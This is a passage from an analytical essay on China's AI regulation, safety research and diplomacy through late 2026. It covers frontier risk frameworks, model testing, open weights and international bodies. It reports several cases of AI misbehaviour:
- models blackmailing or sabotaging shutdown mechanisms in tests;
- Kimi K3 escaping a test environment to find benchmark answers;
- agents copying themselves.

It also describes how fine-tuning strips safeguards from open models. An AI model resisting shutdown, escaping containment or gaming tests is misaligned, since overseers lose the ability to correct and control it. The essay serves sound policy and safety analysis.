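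Companies find the rules burdensome. When Zhipu AI, one of China's best-known model developers, listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, its filing warned investors that it had to comply with half a dozen or more AI regulations. The company said it had to act as a gatekeeper against information that the government considers illegal, and that it couldn't be sure regulators would always find it compliant. Failure "may expose us to significant legal, financial and operational consequences", it wrote. The warning shows that illegal information was the compliance risk the company thought investors should know about. It doesn't show that Zhipu expected trouble, because lawyers routinely list even unlikely risks in such filings.

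### Singer's comparison with California

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told The New York Times that OpenAI and Alibaba face "quite different" legal requirements for testing before release. California's new law requires companies to prepare for an AI system that escapes human control or causes mass deaths, while China's rules focus more on information control and data protection.

Singer is right about the subject matter, although the Californian law is less demanding than this might suggest. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. It doesn't set a standard that models must pass or require the state's approval. If Lantern's developer were Californian, it would have to explain publicly how it assesses catastrophic risk, but it could then release the chatbot. In China, it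 must first satisfy an official, mostly on matters other than catastrophic risk.

A weakness of California's system is that developers largely write their own tests. Chinese regulators have more power over release, but to make it a safeguard against loss of control, they would need to add questions about dangerous capabilities to the assessment and have people able to judge the answers. It still isn't clear which Chinese body would judge them.

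### Does Beijing avoid strict law?

Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University told The New York Times that officials haven't gone further partly because China doesn't want legislation and strict rules, "especially hard law", to weaken companies' incentive to innovate. Singer similarly said the Party doesn't want AI rules to stall the economy or scare off investors, because its legitimacy depends so heavily on growth.

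The history of the rules mostly supports them. Officials removed the harshest data requirement from the 2023 measures and narrowed the scope of the companion rules. Alice Zhu, a lawyer who has represented Alibaba, said some influential technology companies had successfully lobbied for changes to draft policies. The test standard is only a recommendation, and TC260's framework is voluntary.

But Jiang's explanation is incomplete, because Beijing has passed many binding rules on AI. It is willing to burden companies to control information or protect children, but it has been much more hesitant about rules that might slow the development of powerful models. A requirement to test for loss of control would be such a rule, and it would address a danger that no Chinese user has yet complained about.

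Self-driving cars show that regulators are willing to slow a technology down after a visible accident. Chinese carmakers had expected approval for certain autonomous systems in 2025 and had begun preparing for mass production. Regulators slowed the approvals after three university students died in a crash that March while using Xiaomi's assisted-driving mode. Xi asked for monitoring and early warning of technology out of control, which should mean acting before an accident, but in this case regulators acted after one.

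### The position in December 2026

The AI provision in the amended Cybersecurity Law changed little for companies. It commits the state to supporting research and monitoring risks, and gives regulators a firmer legal basis for future rules, but it places no requirements on Lantern's developer. A Guangming Daily article on the law, translated by David Cowhig, has a fitting title about safeguarding AI's "sound development" through the rule of law.

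China still had no general AI law. In March 2026 the justice minister, He Rong, promised faster research on AI legislation that year. At the end of July a spokesperson for the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, promised to speed up the law and called for stronger risk monitoring and a response to AI's effects on jobs and the economy, according to Now Finance's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*. Caixin reported that on 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at the same agency, again promised to speed up "foundational, comprehensive" AI legislation. Wang also spoke of safety standards covering an AI system's whole life cycle. A law that followed that principle could close the gap for models still in the laboratory.

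Three days later, the legislature's standing committee ended a session in which it passed laws on cross-border corruption, public-interest litigation and activities in Antarctica, according to People's Daily Online's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). The session's only reported step on AI was the ratification of the agreement for a new international AI organisation. By then, officials had been promising faster work on an AI law for eight months. Scholars at Zhejiang University had published a proposed text in October, but it has no official standing.

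Regulators did more on agents. In guidelines issued in May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration and other bodies told developers to get better at detecting, interrupting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside poisoned data and manipulated algorithms, The Straits Times reported. They also call for users to keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. Of the official instructions, these best match the warning in Xinhua's January feature, and they deal with problems that companies can already observe. But they are only guidelines, which makes them weaker than the measures on chatbots and companions, and they concern agents in use more than tests before release.

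China was also preparing technical standards. At a meeting in Shanghai on 12 and 13 May, TC260's working group on AI safety discussed 16 proposed national standards with more than 350 people from over 200 organisations, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). In July the authorities began building a safety benchmark for large models. Richard Chen's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (2026) gives data leaks and hallucinations (confident false answers) as examples of what the benchmark addresses. Both are worth measuring, but measuring them does not test for loss of control.

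The closest thing to a new restriction on releasing models came from trade policy. After Xi's speech in Shanghai that July, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China wrote for Sinica Podcast that Beijing might tighten control over new open-source models and the distribution of their weights. In October, the government proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models and agents. Days later, according to ChinaTechNews's *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), an account affiliated with state television said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them for overseas use.

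Under the proposal, foreigners could keep using Lantern through a website or app without new permission. The controls would apply if its developer transferred the underlying technology or let a customer run it on servers abroad. Officials would be deciding where Chinese technology may go, not whether it is safe. Still, a model's weights are almost impossible to recall once people have downloaded them, so a check is most useful before release. Regulators who already require registration at that point could add a test for dangerous capabilities without building a new system.

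## Who in China works on loss of control, and what do developers do?

If regulators decided to test models for dangerous capabilities, they would probably turn to a handful of institutes in Beijing and Shanghai. Researchers there have studied AI deception, self-copying and escape from human control for several years, and some of them advise the government. China's leading AI companies have shown less interest, although in 2026 two of them changed how they released a model, citing the danger of misuse.

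### Who worries, and who has other priorities

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces Chinese concern about catastrophic AI risk to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. This concern became more respectable in 2023, when senior Chinese figures attended Britain's AI Safety Summit and others signed an international statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The best-known members of this camp are probably Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, China's only winner of the Turing Award for computer science, and Zeng Yi, who leads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Zeng's group produced *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests that covers autonomous agents and robots as well as catastrophic and existential risks.

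In July 2026 a team under Yao Xu at Fudan University argued that governments could act too late on AI, or tighten the rules over a breakthrough that hasn't happened, because experts have no agreed way to tell when AI has reached human-level generality. The team also worries about models that appear to obey while hiding what they are doing. Most of its evidence comes from tests of American models. In one test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 84% of scenarios when threatened with shutdown. In another, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79% of runs. These situations were artificial, and a Chinese developer could easily decide that the results don't apply to its own models.

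Jiang Tianjiao, a co-author of the Fudan report, told The New York Times that Beijing avoids hard law on AI so as not to weaken innovation. Some Chinese scholars evidently take loss of control seriously but still don't want strict legislation.

Others think the danger is real but distant, like the state-affiliated think tank that ranked it a medium-to-low priority. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a report from the World Internet Conference, a state-backed body in Beijing, ranks misuse and crime, unreliable information, and failures in critical systems as the most pressing concerns. It says catastrophic risks, including loss of control, "remain insufficiently understood". Zeng himself co-led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University, and contributors came from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and MiniMax. The report's ranking is probably a compromise,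 given how many companies were involved.

The report's recommendations are stronger than that ranking suggests. For harms that could be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, with thresholds set in advance. It also recommends that people keep the means to take over a system, return it to an earlier version or shut it down.

Much of the disagreement depends on how soon AI might speed up its own development, since someone who expects gradual improvement in office software has little reason to plan for a system that nobody can stop. Zheng Nanning, the scientist who lectured the Politburo in 2025, later warned about AI that repeatedly improves itself. But Brian Tse of Concordia AI says Chinese developers think more about useful products than about such a feedback loop or when AGI will arrive, according to The Cognitive Revolution's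 *Chinese AI*, an interview podcast. Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society heard much the same at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. He writes in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) that Chinese laboratories define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several.

### Who reaches the leadership?

All three scientists known to have lectured the Politburo at its sessions on AI and future industries have some connection with AI safety. Gao Wen of Peking University, who spoke in 2018, co-wrote a 2021 paper on the safety risks of "strong" AI and how to counter them. Zheng gave his warning about self-improvement only after his lecture. Yu Xiaohui, who lectured on 30 January 2026, heads the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), whose staff test AI models for safety.

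These connections don't show what the leaders heard. Gao's paper came three years after his lecture, and Yu's subject was future industries in general. All three men are senior figures in Chinese technology, so the Party also had obvious reasons to choose each of them that had nothing to do with runaway AI. Zhou Bowen, who briefed Premier Li Qiang in February 2026, is a stronger case, because his Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory had already published a framework for catastrophic AI risk. But Li's reported remarks afterwards were mostly about growth.

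Singer and colleagues describe academics as one of the main channels through which policy ideas reach Party leaders. Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua, is an important outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. Fu Ying, also associated with Tsinghua, is a former vice minister of foreign affairs. Singer and colleagues thought Xi's April 2025 speech on AI suggested that this group might be influencing him, which is plausible but hard to check.

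The best-documented route from experts to official policy is through technical standards. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), many of China's leading experts on AI policy and testing helped write TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, and its acknowledgements name research laboratories and influential technical bodies close to the government. Version 2.0 made preventing loss of control a governing principle. Xi first spoke publicly about preventing it in AI ten months later, in Shanghai. Paul Triolo reports in the Asia Society collection that a leading safety researcher at the conference joked that Xi's comments on safety "could have been written by me".

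So the worried scientists have real access to officials and have probably shaped official documents. The evidence that they shaped Xi's own words in January 2026 is much weaker.

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

Fu, Yao and Xue are the leading figures in the China AI Safety and Development Association, which launched in February 2025 alongside the AI Action Summit in Paris. Its organisers call it China's version of an AI safety institute, the type of government body that Britain and the United States set up in 2023 to study and test advanced models.

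The association's Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, translates as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". This describes it better than its English name, because it is a coalition of existing organisations, including Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, CAICT and the Shanghai laboratory. Its listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua.

The China Center for Information Industry Development is a less obvious member. It belongs to the industry ministry and coordinates trade groups such as the semiconductor association. Singer and colleagues suggest it might be there to provide administrative support, or to represent industry among the safety specialists.

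Singer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the association mainly represents China in discussions with foreign institutes and advises the government. They found few signs that it tested models or had any role in regulating Chinese companies. Its leaders say they have the government's support, and Singer and colleagues find this credible, but the formal relationship is unclear. The researchers suspect Beijing backed the association largely because it wanted to take part in international discussions.

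The network structure lets Chinese officials avoid choosing one institute over its rivals and take part in talks on frontier risk without putting new duties on the country's companies. Canada, France and India have also built their institutes from existing organisations.

But a network can't replace a testing body. One of the most detailed public assessments of a Chinese model's hacking ability came from the British institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart (CAISI), which tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 around the time of its release in July (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

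The Shanghai laboratory could probably do similar work. Triolo considers it perhaps the most technically capable evaluator in China, because its staff train large models and run OpenCompass, a platform with hundreds of tests. But he sees little public evidence that it can demand access to a company's model before release, or that its findings affect whether regulators approve one. The laboratory also develops its own models, so it might have to judge its competitors. If Beijing wanted an independent national tester, it would have to give an institution those legal powers and deal with this conflict of interest.

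### How the Shanghai framework works

The Shanghai laboratory and Concordia AI published the first version of their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025 and a second in July 2026. It is a voluntary guide for developers of general-purpose models, separate from TC260's similarly named document. In November 2026, Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI (formerly Zhipu) added a companion guide, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which explains the method and adapts it to models that anyone can download.

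Suppose the company behind Lantern, the invented chatbot from Hangzhou, decided to follow the framework. It would go through six stages.

The first step is to identify what could go wrong. The framework covers misuse, accidents, loss of control and wider effects on society. For example, the company would describe who might use Lantern to cause harm, or how Lantern might cause harm without anyone intending it.

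The next stage is setting thresholds. A "red line" is an outcome the company must not accept, and a "yellow line" is an early warning that a model is approaching one. The second version sets red lines for cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. One red line in the 2025 version was lowering the barriers to acquiring and spreading harmful biological agents, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

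To decide whether a model crosses a line, assessors consider its abilities, where people will use it, and who or what might set off the harm. The same knowledge of viruses is more dangerous in an anonymous public service than in a locked hospital system. The companion guide adds society's ability to withstand the harm, so better screening of DNA orders, for example, could make a previously unacceptable model acceptable.

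In the third stage, the company tests Lantern before and during development, before release, and after release. For biology, the 2025 version calls for two existing question sets, WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench. These are cheap and easy to repeat, but a model that knows a lot of biology may not be much help in a laboratory.

The fourth and fifth stages turn the results into a decision. The assessors put Lantern in a green, yellow or red zone, and each zone has its own response:

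| Zone | If the company hosts the model | If it wants to publish the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Deploy with standard precautions | Publish, with documentation and a way to collect reports of problems |
| Yellow | Check users' identities, filter requests and answers, control where the model is used | Release in stages, admit only vetted users, or keep hosting the model while deciding |
| Red | Restrict deployment and possibly further development | Suspend release; if the weights are already public, platforms and users have to respond |

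If Lantern falls in the yellow or red zone, the company adds safeguards and reassesses it until the remaining risk is acceptable. The last stage, governance, covers oversight of the whole process, including risk committees, review boards and clear responsibility for decisions.

This is far closer to a working procedure for loss of control than anything in China's binding rules. Its weakness is that the company tests its own models, picks the zone and enforces the result itself. A developer under commercial pressure could justify rating a borderline model yellow.

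### What Chinese tests have found

The laboratory tried out its own method in July 2025, in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). Its researchers tested recent Chinese and foreign models in seven areas:

- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical risks
- persuasion and manipulation
- uncontrolled AI research and development
- strategic deception
- self-replication
- collusion between AI systems

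No model crossed a red line, and none crossed even the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and some models built for step-by-step reasoning also crossed it for deception or self-replication.

The reassuring result on hacking quickly went out of date. A year later, the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 in a simulated attack on a company network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended business systems by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that the model also helped with offensive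 hacking tasks without objecting.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, version 1.5 (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), updated the Shanghai researchers' study in February 2026. It focuses on five areas, including self-replication and uncontrolled AI research, so the laboratory clearly considers loss of control worth measuring repeatedly.

A different group at Fudan, led by the computer scientists Pan Xudong and Yang Min, ran the Chinese experiment most directly about escape. In March 2025 they reported tests of 32 AI systems, each a language model connected to software tools. Eleven of the systems created separate, running copies of themselves without human help. One of these used a model with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), which is small enough to run on a personal computer.

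The result shows that even models far weaker than the best ones of 2026 can copy themselves. It is much weaker evidence of whether a model would do so when nobody wanted it to, or whether it could survive on computers that other people control and monitor.

Concordia AI runs a platform that regularly rates the risks of frontier models. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but that progress on loss of control had stalled. Companies may be fixing what they are asked to fix, since governments and customers complain about chatbots that help criminals but rarely about models that resist supervision. In August Concordia reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed an important threshold.

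These ratings are useful because so few Chinese organisations publish anything comparable. However, Concordia AI also helped to write the Shanghai framework, and it wrote the companion guide with Z.AI, a company whose models it might well rate. Much of what foreigners know about Chinese AI safety also comes from Concordia AI. There is no sign that this has distorted its findings, and its reports on loss of control are unflattering to developers. Still, it would be better to have several independent raters.

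### What companies promise and publish

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, DeepSeek and Zhipu, signed voluntary safety commitments organised by an industry alliance with close ties to CAICT. They promised, among other things, to set up risk management teams, attack their own models to find weaknesses, and be more open about what their models can do. A newer version asks companies to do more to assess how people might abuse advanced AI, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. That request doesn't cover a model that escapes by itself.

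Most companies haven't kept the promise of openness very well, judging by how few published safety results SemiAnalysis found, although its count included models from before the commitments. Readers will usually find nothing on whether a particular model deceives its developers.

At a conference in Shanghai, Graylin found that laboratories generally treated safety as compliance with government rules, which they already considered a burden, and that loss of control was largely absent from their priorities. Triolo was struck at the same conference by how far Chinese thinking on safety had advanced in a year. The accounts are compatible because Triolo was mostly describing research institutes and standards bodies. The people who study loss of control mostly work in different organisations from the people who build the strongest models.

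Companies put effort into what regulators check. When the American institute CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, it found heavy censorship in Chinese but relatively little in English, Spanish or Arabic, which fits China's content rules. By contrast, Concordia AI reported that a state-affiliated think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

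Several people told Graylin that American restrictions on advanced chips made the problem worse, because a company short of computing power will skimp on testing. This is probably partly true, since thorough tests of an agent can take a lot of computing power. But these people have an obvious interest in saying so, and a chip shortage doesn't explain why companies fail to publish the tests they do run.

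Some developers became more careful in the second half of 2026. In August Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, saying that people could use it for harm as well as good. Selected security partners examined the model first, then other users got access through Z.AI's own service, and the company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Concordia AI reported in October that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had created a new safety department.

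### Moonshot cuts its model's hacking skills

Moonshot went further than Z.AI by changing the model itself. On 23 October 2026 it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a successor to Kimi K3 with about three trillion parameters. The company said it had removed cyberattack material from its training text and from the practice environments where the model learns by trial and error. The model kept its general programming skills, according to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026).

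In August, Kimi K3 escaped from a British test environment to look for a benchmark's answers online, which gave the company a reason to be careful.

To measure the effect, Moonshot compared the new model with a similar version trained without the cuts. Both had to find and exploit real software flaws in a controlled setting. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the company's results:

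| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

Moonshot's cuts slowed the growth in its model's hacking ability but came nowhere near reversing it. They roughly doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, a real sacrifice for a company that competes on performance. The new model still solved more than twice as many tasks as Kimi K3 had three months earlier. The score rose by about 48 points and would have risen by about 57 without the cuts.

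A larger reduction might be difficult. Finding security flaws takes much the same understanding of code as fixing them, so a company can't remove all of a model's hacking ability without making it worse at programming. Moonshot says the model remained almost level with Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of coding agents.

Moonshot said it aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and the test scores are consistent with that aim. The uncut version would have beaten DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which people could already download, while the released version scored slightly below it. Taken alone, Kimi K3.1 Pro therefore gave little new capability to a hacker with access to DeepSeek's model, at least on this test.

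However, if every company follows this standard and compares its model with the most dangerous one already available, a single careless release raises the limit for everyone. Tse and colleagues make the related point that small increases in risk can add up over many releases, even when each looks acceptable.

It is also unclear how long the cuts will last. Tse and colleagues consider filtering a model's original training data one of the most durable protections, because a user can't reactivate a skill the model never learned. But Moonshot built Kimi K3.1 Pro by training Kimi K3 further, so the new model may have kept what K3 had learned. Moonshot also planned to publish the weights by 4 November, and it can't stop anyone with enough computing power from training a downloaded copy on the missing material.

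The whole exercise was about misuse. Weaker hacking skills may make it harder for a model to break out of a test environment, which helps a little with loss of control. But they don't reduce the model's tendency to try, which was the more worrying part of Kimi K3's behaviour in August.

### What happens to control after the weights are public?

A company that hosts its model can watch for abuse, block users, correct faults and switch the model off. It gives up nearly all of this control when it publishes the weights. Other people can then run the model on their own computers, where the developer can't see what they do, and they get later corrections only if they install them.

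They can also remove the safeguards. Developers use extra training to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, and more training can undo it. Tse and colleagues cite research in which a small number of harmful examples was enough. In other work, training on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated advanced methods for making a model "forget" dangerous knowledge. Most users couldn't do this with a three-trillion-parameter model, which needs expensive computers, but one skilled team can strip the safeguards and publish the altered version for everyone else.

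Supporters of open weights have good arguments too. Outside researchers can check a developer's claims, and some work on how models reason requires access to the weights. Hospitals and governments can use a model without sending private data to a foreign company. Smaller countries can adapt it to their own languages, and power over AI is less concentrated in a few firms.

Openness can also help defenders. Moonshot says open models allow more organisations to find flaws in their own software, including old systems that nobody else looks after. In July 2026, during a cyber incident involving an OpenAI model, the American company Hugging Face asked a closed American model for help with its defence and was refused, so it used the open model GLM-5.2 instead. Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI policy, describes the episode in the Asia Society collection. The refusal shows that strict safeguards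 can hinder defenders, but a single incident can't show whether defenders gain more from open models than attackers do.

Beijing has its own reasons for favouring open-weight models. Cheung and Wang (2026) write in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that openness helps make up for China's shortage of computing power and gives domestic chipmakers popular models to design for. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models* argues that it also puts Chinese technology into products around the world and may make the developers of those products think better of China. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, expect this spread to affect which countries depend on whose technology.

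Specialists have paid less attention to what open weights mean for loss of control. Tse and colleagues do not examine loss of control in detail in their guide, because they found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. They still apply the guide's red line for loss of control to open models, and they promise to revisit the question if new evidence appears.

Their reading of the evidence is fair, but there are reasons to expect a connection. One barrier to escape is that a model on a company's servers would have to steal its own weights to start a copy elsewhere. An agent running on an open model could download the weights from a public website. Human takeover, rollback and shutdown, which Zeng's group wants for the gravest risks, also require somebody to be in charge of the system. Users can switch off their own copies of an open model, but nobody can switch off all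 of them. On the other hand, people who study an open model might discover bad tendencies that its developer missed, and could do so before anyone builds a more dangerous model.

Chinese officials seem to be moving toward a compromise. Cheung and Wang describe an emerging tiered system in which companies could freely release models with basic capabilities, models with frontier capabilities would go through a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay inside China. In July, laboratory leaders told Graylin that the government wasn't pressing them to close their models. A security review would need tests like those the Shanghai laboratory and Zeng's institute already run, and for the first time a bad result could stop a Chinese company from publishing a model.

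## What has Beijing told the world about frontier AI risk?

When Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, one of his first recommendations to other governments was to encourage open source and sharing. Later in the speech he told them that AI must always stay under human control, and that precautions against losing control must improve as the technology speeds up.

His audience included the president of Kazakhstan, the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres. He spoke in public, so there is no doubt about which words were his, unlike in January. It is less clear what they commit China to.

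### The Shanghai speech

In the official English version of his speech, *Full text* (2026), Xi asks the conference how people should get along with machines that think, how they can stay secure when algorithms take part in decisions, how governance can keep up when technology challenges ethics, and how everyone can benefit from AI when the gap between countries keeps widening. He spends much of the rest of the speech answering the last question.

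Xi organises his answers as four "observations", on openness, risk, culture and global governance. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group thought it notable that risk was so high on the list. She wrote in DigiChina that leaders had previously left safety for the end of their remarks or mentioned it briefly alongside other topics.

The observation on risk says that AI should be a "trusted tool for humanity" (人类的可信工具). Yao Xu of Fudan University explained the idea a month later in *New Coordinates for Global AI Governance, Read Through a Single Statement*, an article for Xinhua about the conference's final statement. Yao (2026) wrote that AI must remain a tool that serves people and must not come to govern their choices. Rebecca Arcesati found a similar idea in an essay that the Party's top theory journal published the day before Xi spoke. The essay treated preserving people's judgment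 and power as part of human control. Concerns about "human control" may therefore cover people handing over too many decisions as well as machines that disobey.

Xi then asks governments to take seriously AI's "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险), without giving examples. His drafters probably borrowed the two terms from TC260's Framework 2.0, which uses them to distinguish flaws within the technology from the wider effects of its use. "Derivative" would be a better translation than "secondary", which makes those effects sound less important.

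Arcesati reads "inherent" as a hint that Xi might be worried about safety flaws in model design. But the Framework classifies AI escaping human control as a derivative risk. Xi's two terms therefore cover loss of control but don't show how he thinks it would happen.

He proposes new laws and the familiar measures of monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent abuse and "ensure that AI is always under human control".

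The phrase "loss of control" appears only near the end. In the Chinese text, Xi says that the faster AI advances, the more firmly people must hold to the right direction, the more precisely they must judge how much to regulate, and the more promptly they must improve measures to prevent loss of control. The English version reads "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", which weakens the connection between the speed of AI progress and the urgency of those measures.

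Elsewhere the translation makes Xi sound more cautious than he was. In Chinese, he says China gives equal weight to development and security (发展和安全并重), a formula familiar to Chinese officials. In the English version for foreign readers, he says China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development".

### What changed after January

| Subject | January 2026 | Shanghai, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
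| AI's importance | Xi, quoted by Xinhua: an "epoch-making" change after steam, electricity and the internet | Xi names the same three inventions before turning to AI |
| Dangers | Xi in *Qiushi*: "some latent dangers"; Xinhua's reporters: false information, data theft | "Inherent and secondary risks", with no examples |
| What may get out of control | "Technology" | AI |
| Cause | Xinhua's reporters: people applying AI and other frontier technologies improperly; Xi at the Politburo session: none given | None given, but faster progress makes precautions more urgent |
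| Remedy | Monitoring, early warning and emergency response, for future technologies in general | The same three measures and new laws, for AI |
| Timing | Xinhua's reporters: act early, while problems are small | Improve the measures promptly |
| Aim | Use the opportunity and avoid risk | Keep AI always under human control |

In July Xi himself linked AI to loss of control. In the January texts only Xinhua's reporters had made that link, and they gave misuse as the cause. Xi listed preventing abuse and keeping AI under human control as separate aims, which leaves open the possibility that a system could go wrong without anyone misusing it.

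That brings him closer to what foreign researchers mean by loss of control, but he doesn't describe a system that deceives its developers or resists being switched off. Arcesati thought it wasn't clear from the speech that China's leaders worry about alignment as the international AI safety community understands it.

The official summaries were incomplete, as they were for his speech of 30 January. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's readout, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), is long and includes the passage on human control, but it omits the sentences on a "trusted tool" and loss of control. Xinhua's shorter report, *Xi says AI presents opportunities, governance challenges* (2026), gives only the four questions and a little context, but state television put human control in the headline of its video.

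The ministry's editors included the number of countries that would receive a weather-warning system but left out loss of control, so they evidently didn't consider it one of his main points.

### Beijing's position since 2023

The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, already said that AI should always remain under human control. It called for testing and assessment according to the level of risk, equal rights for all countries to develop AI, and discussions within the UN about a new international body. It also opposed exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI.

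Two weeks later, China joined the United States, Britain, 25 other countries and the European Union in the Bletchley Declaration, the joint statement of Britain's AI Safety Summit. The declaration said the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. The main dangers it named were deliberate misuse and unintended problems of control, where a model doesn't follow human intentions. China therefore endorsed a clearer account of loss of control in 2023 than Xi gave in 2026. But it was accepting a text negotiated by many governments, and the text placed no specific duties on any of them.

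Later gatherings gave more attention to development. At a Paris summit in February 2025, China and 57 other countries signed an appeal for "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI that the United States and Britain refused to sign, according to Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security* (2025).

At the opening of the Shanghai conference that July, Premier Li Qiang said the world urgently needed more agreement on how to balance development and security. He also warned that "technological monopolies" would leave AI to a few countries and companies, and promised to share China's advances, especially with developing countries. The government published a Global AI Governance Action Plan at the same conference.

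The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan describes the following year as a move from principles to institutions, training and practical projects. The Chinese original of its report says safety is still the bottom line internationally, but access and capacity building (helping countries acquire skills and infrastructure) are gaining prominence. The Fudan scholars blame Western governments for playing down safety. They point out that the Paris summit and the 2026 summit in India shifted attention to investment and innovation, and that Britain and the United States renamed their AI safety institutes. The complaint is fair, but China's own diplomacy was also concentrating on development.

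### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Li also proposed an international body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in July 2025, and Xi promoted it at a summit of Pacific economies later that year, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Governments signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, the day before Xi's speech.

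Twenty-nine countries signed that day, including Russia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Indonesia, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). DW counted 12 Asian and 10 African countries among the signatories, along with Brazil, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela. At the end of July, state television reported eight more: Brunei, Vietnam, Iran, Georgia, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Dominica. By 9 November the foreign ministry counted 38 founding members.

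China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November in a one-sentence decision, making China the first member to do so. Three days later, the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China would keep working to get the organisation running, and that the organisation would focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for developing countries. So in late 2026 WAICO had a treaty, a host city and a list of members, but wasn't yet a working institution.

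WAICO appears to have little power. According to Xinhua's account of the agreement, it will promote cooperation and try to ensure that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair". The conference's final statement lists WAICO's principles, including equality and respect for national sovereignty. Neither text mentions power to inspect a model, set a binding limit or punish a member. WAICO might still help governments choose and test AI for their hospitals or ministries if they have no experts of their own. It could do much less about the most dangerous models, because most of the companies that build them are American and the United States hasn't joined.

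WAICO also fits awkwardly with Beijing's support for the UN. China's 2023 initiative proposed discussing a new body within the UN framework, but WAICO operates outside the UN system, according to Caixin Global (2026). Chinese officials reply that it upholds the UN Charter, and Guterres attended the signing. The UN's own forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, gathered all 193 member states in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Tanner and colleagues note that its current mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027. If the UN doesn't extend that mandate, WAICO, a permanent organisation in Shanghai, could face less competition.

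### What the chair's statement commits anyone to

As host, China issued a statement of 15 points during the conference. The news site Jiemian published the English text as *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference*. Five points deal mainly with risk and how to govern it:

- Governments should build systems of law, monitoring, warning and emergency response, manage AI by level of risk, and keep it under human control.
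- The world's leading AI companies should be prudent in their research, put guardrails on large models and deploy frontier models safely, because AI could threaten finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport.
- Developers should give AI agents clear limits on what they may decide, with ways to trace their actions and raise an alarm.
- Countries should act together against misuse by terrorists and criminals, and set up crisis management and emergency response on a global scale.
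- The UN should have the central role, and countries should support its Global Dialogue and its independent scientific panel.

The point about companies is probably the most useful for anyone worried about frontier risk. It names frontier models and addresses their developers, whereas Chinese diplomatic texts usually address governments. The point about agents is also fairly concrete. Yao argues that the statement moves AI governance from general principles toward specific objects and stages, and he is right about the points on companies and agents.

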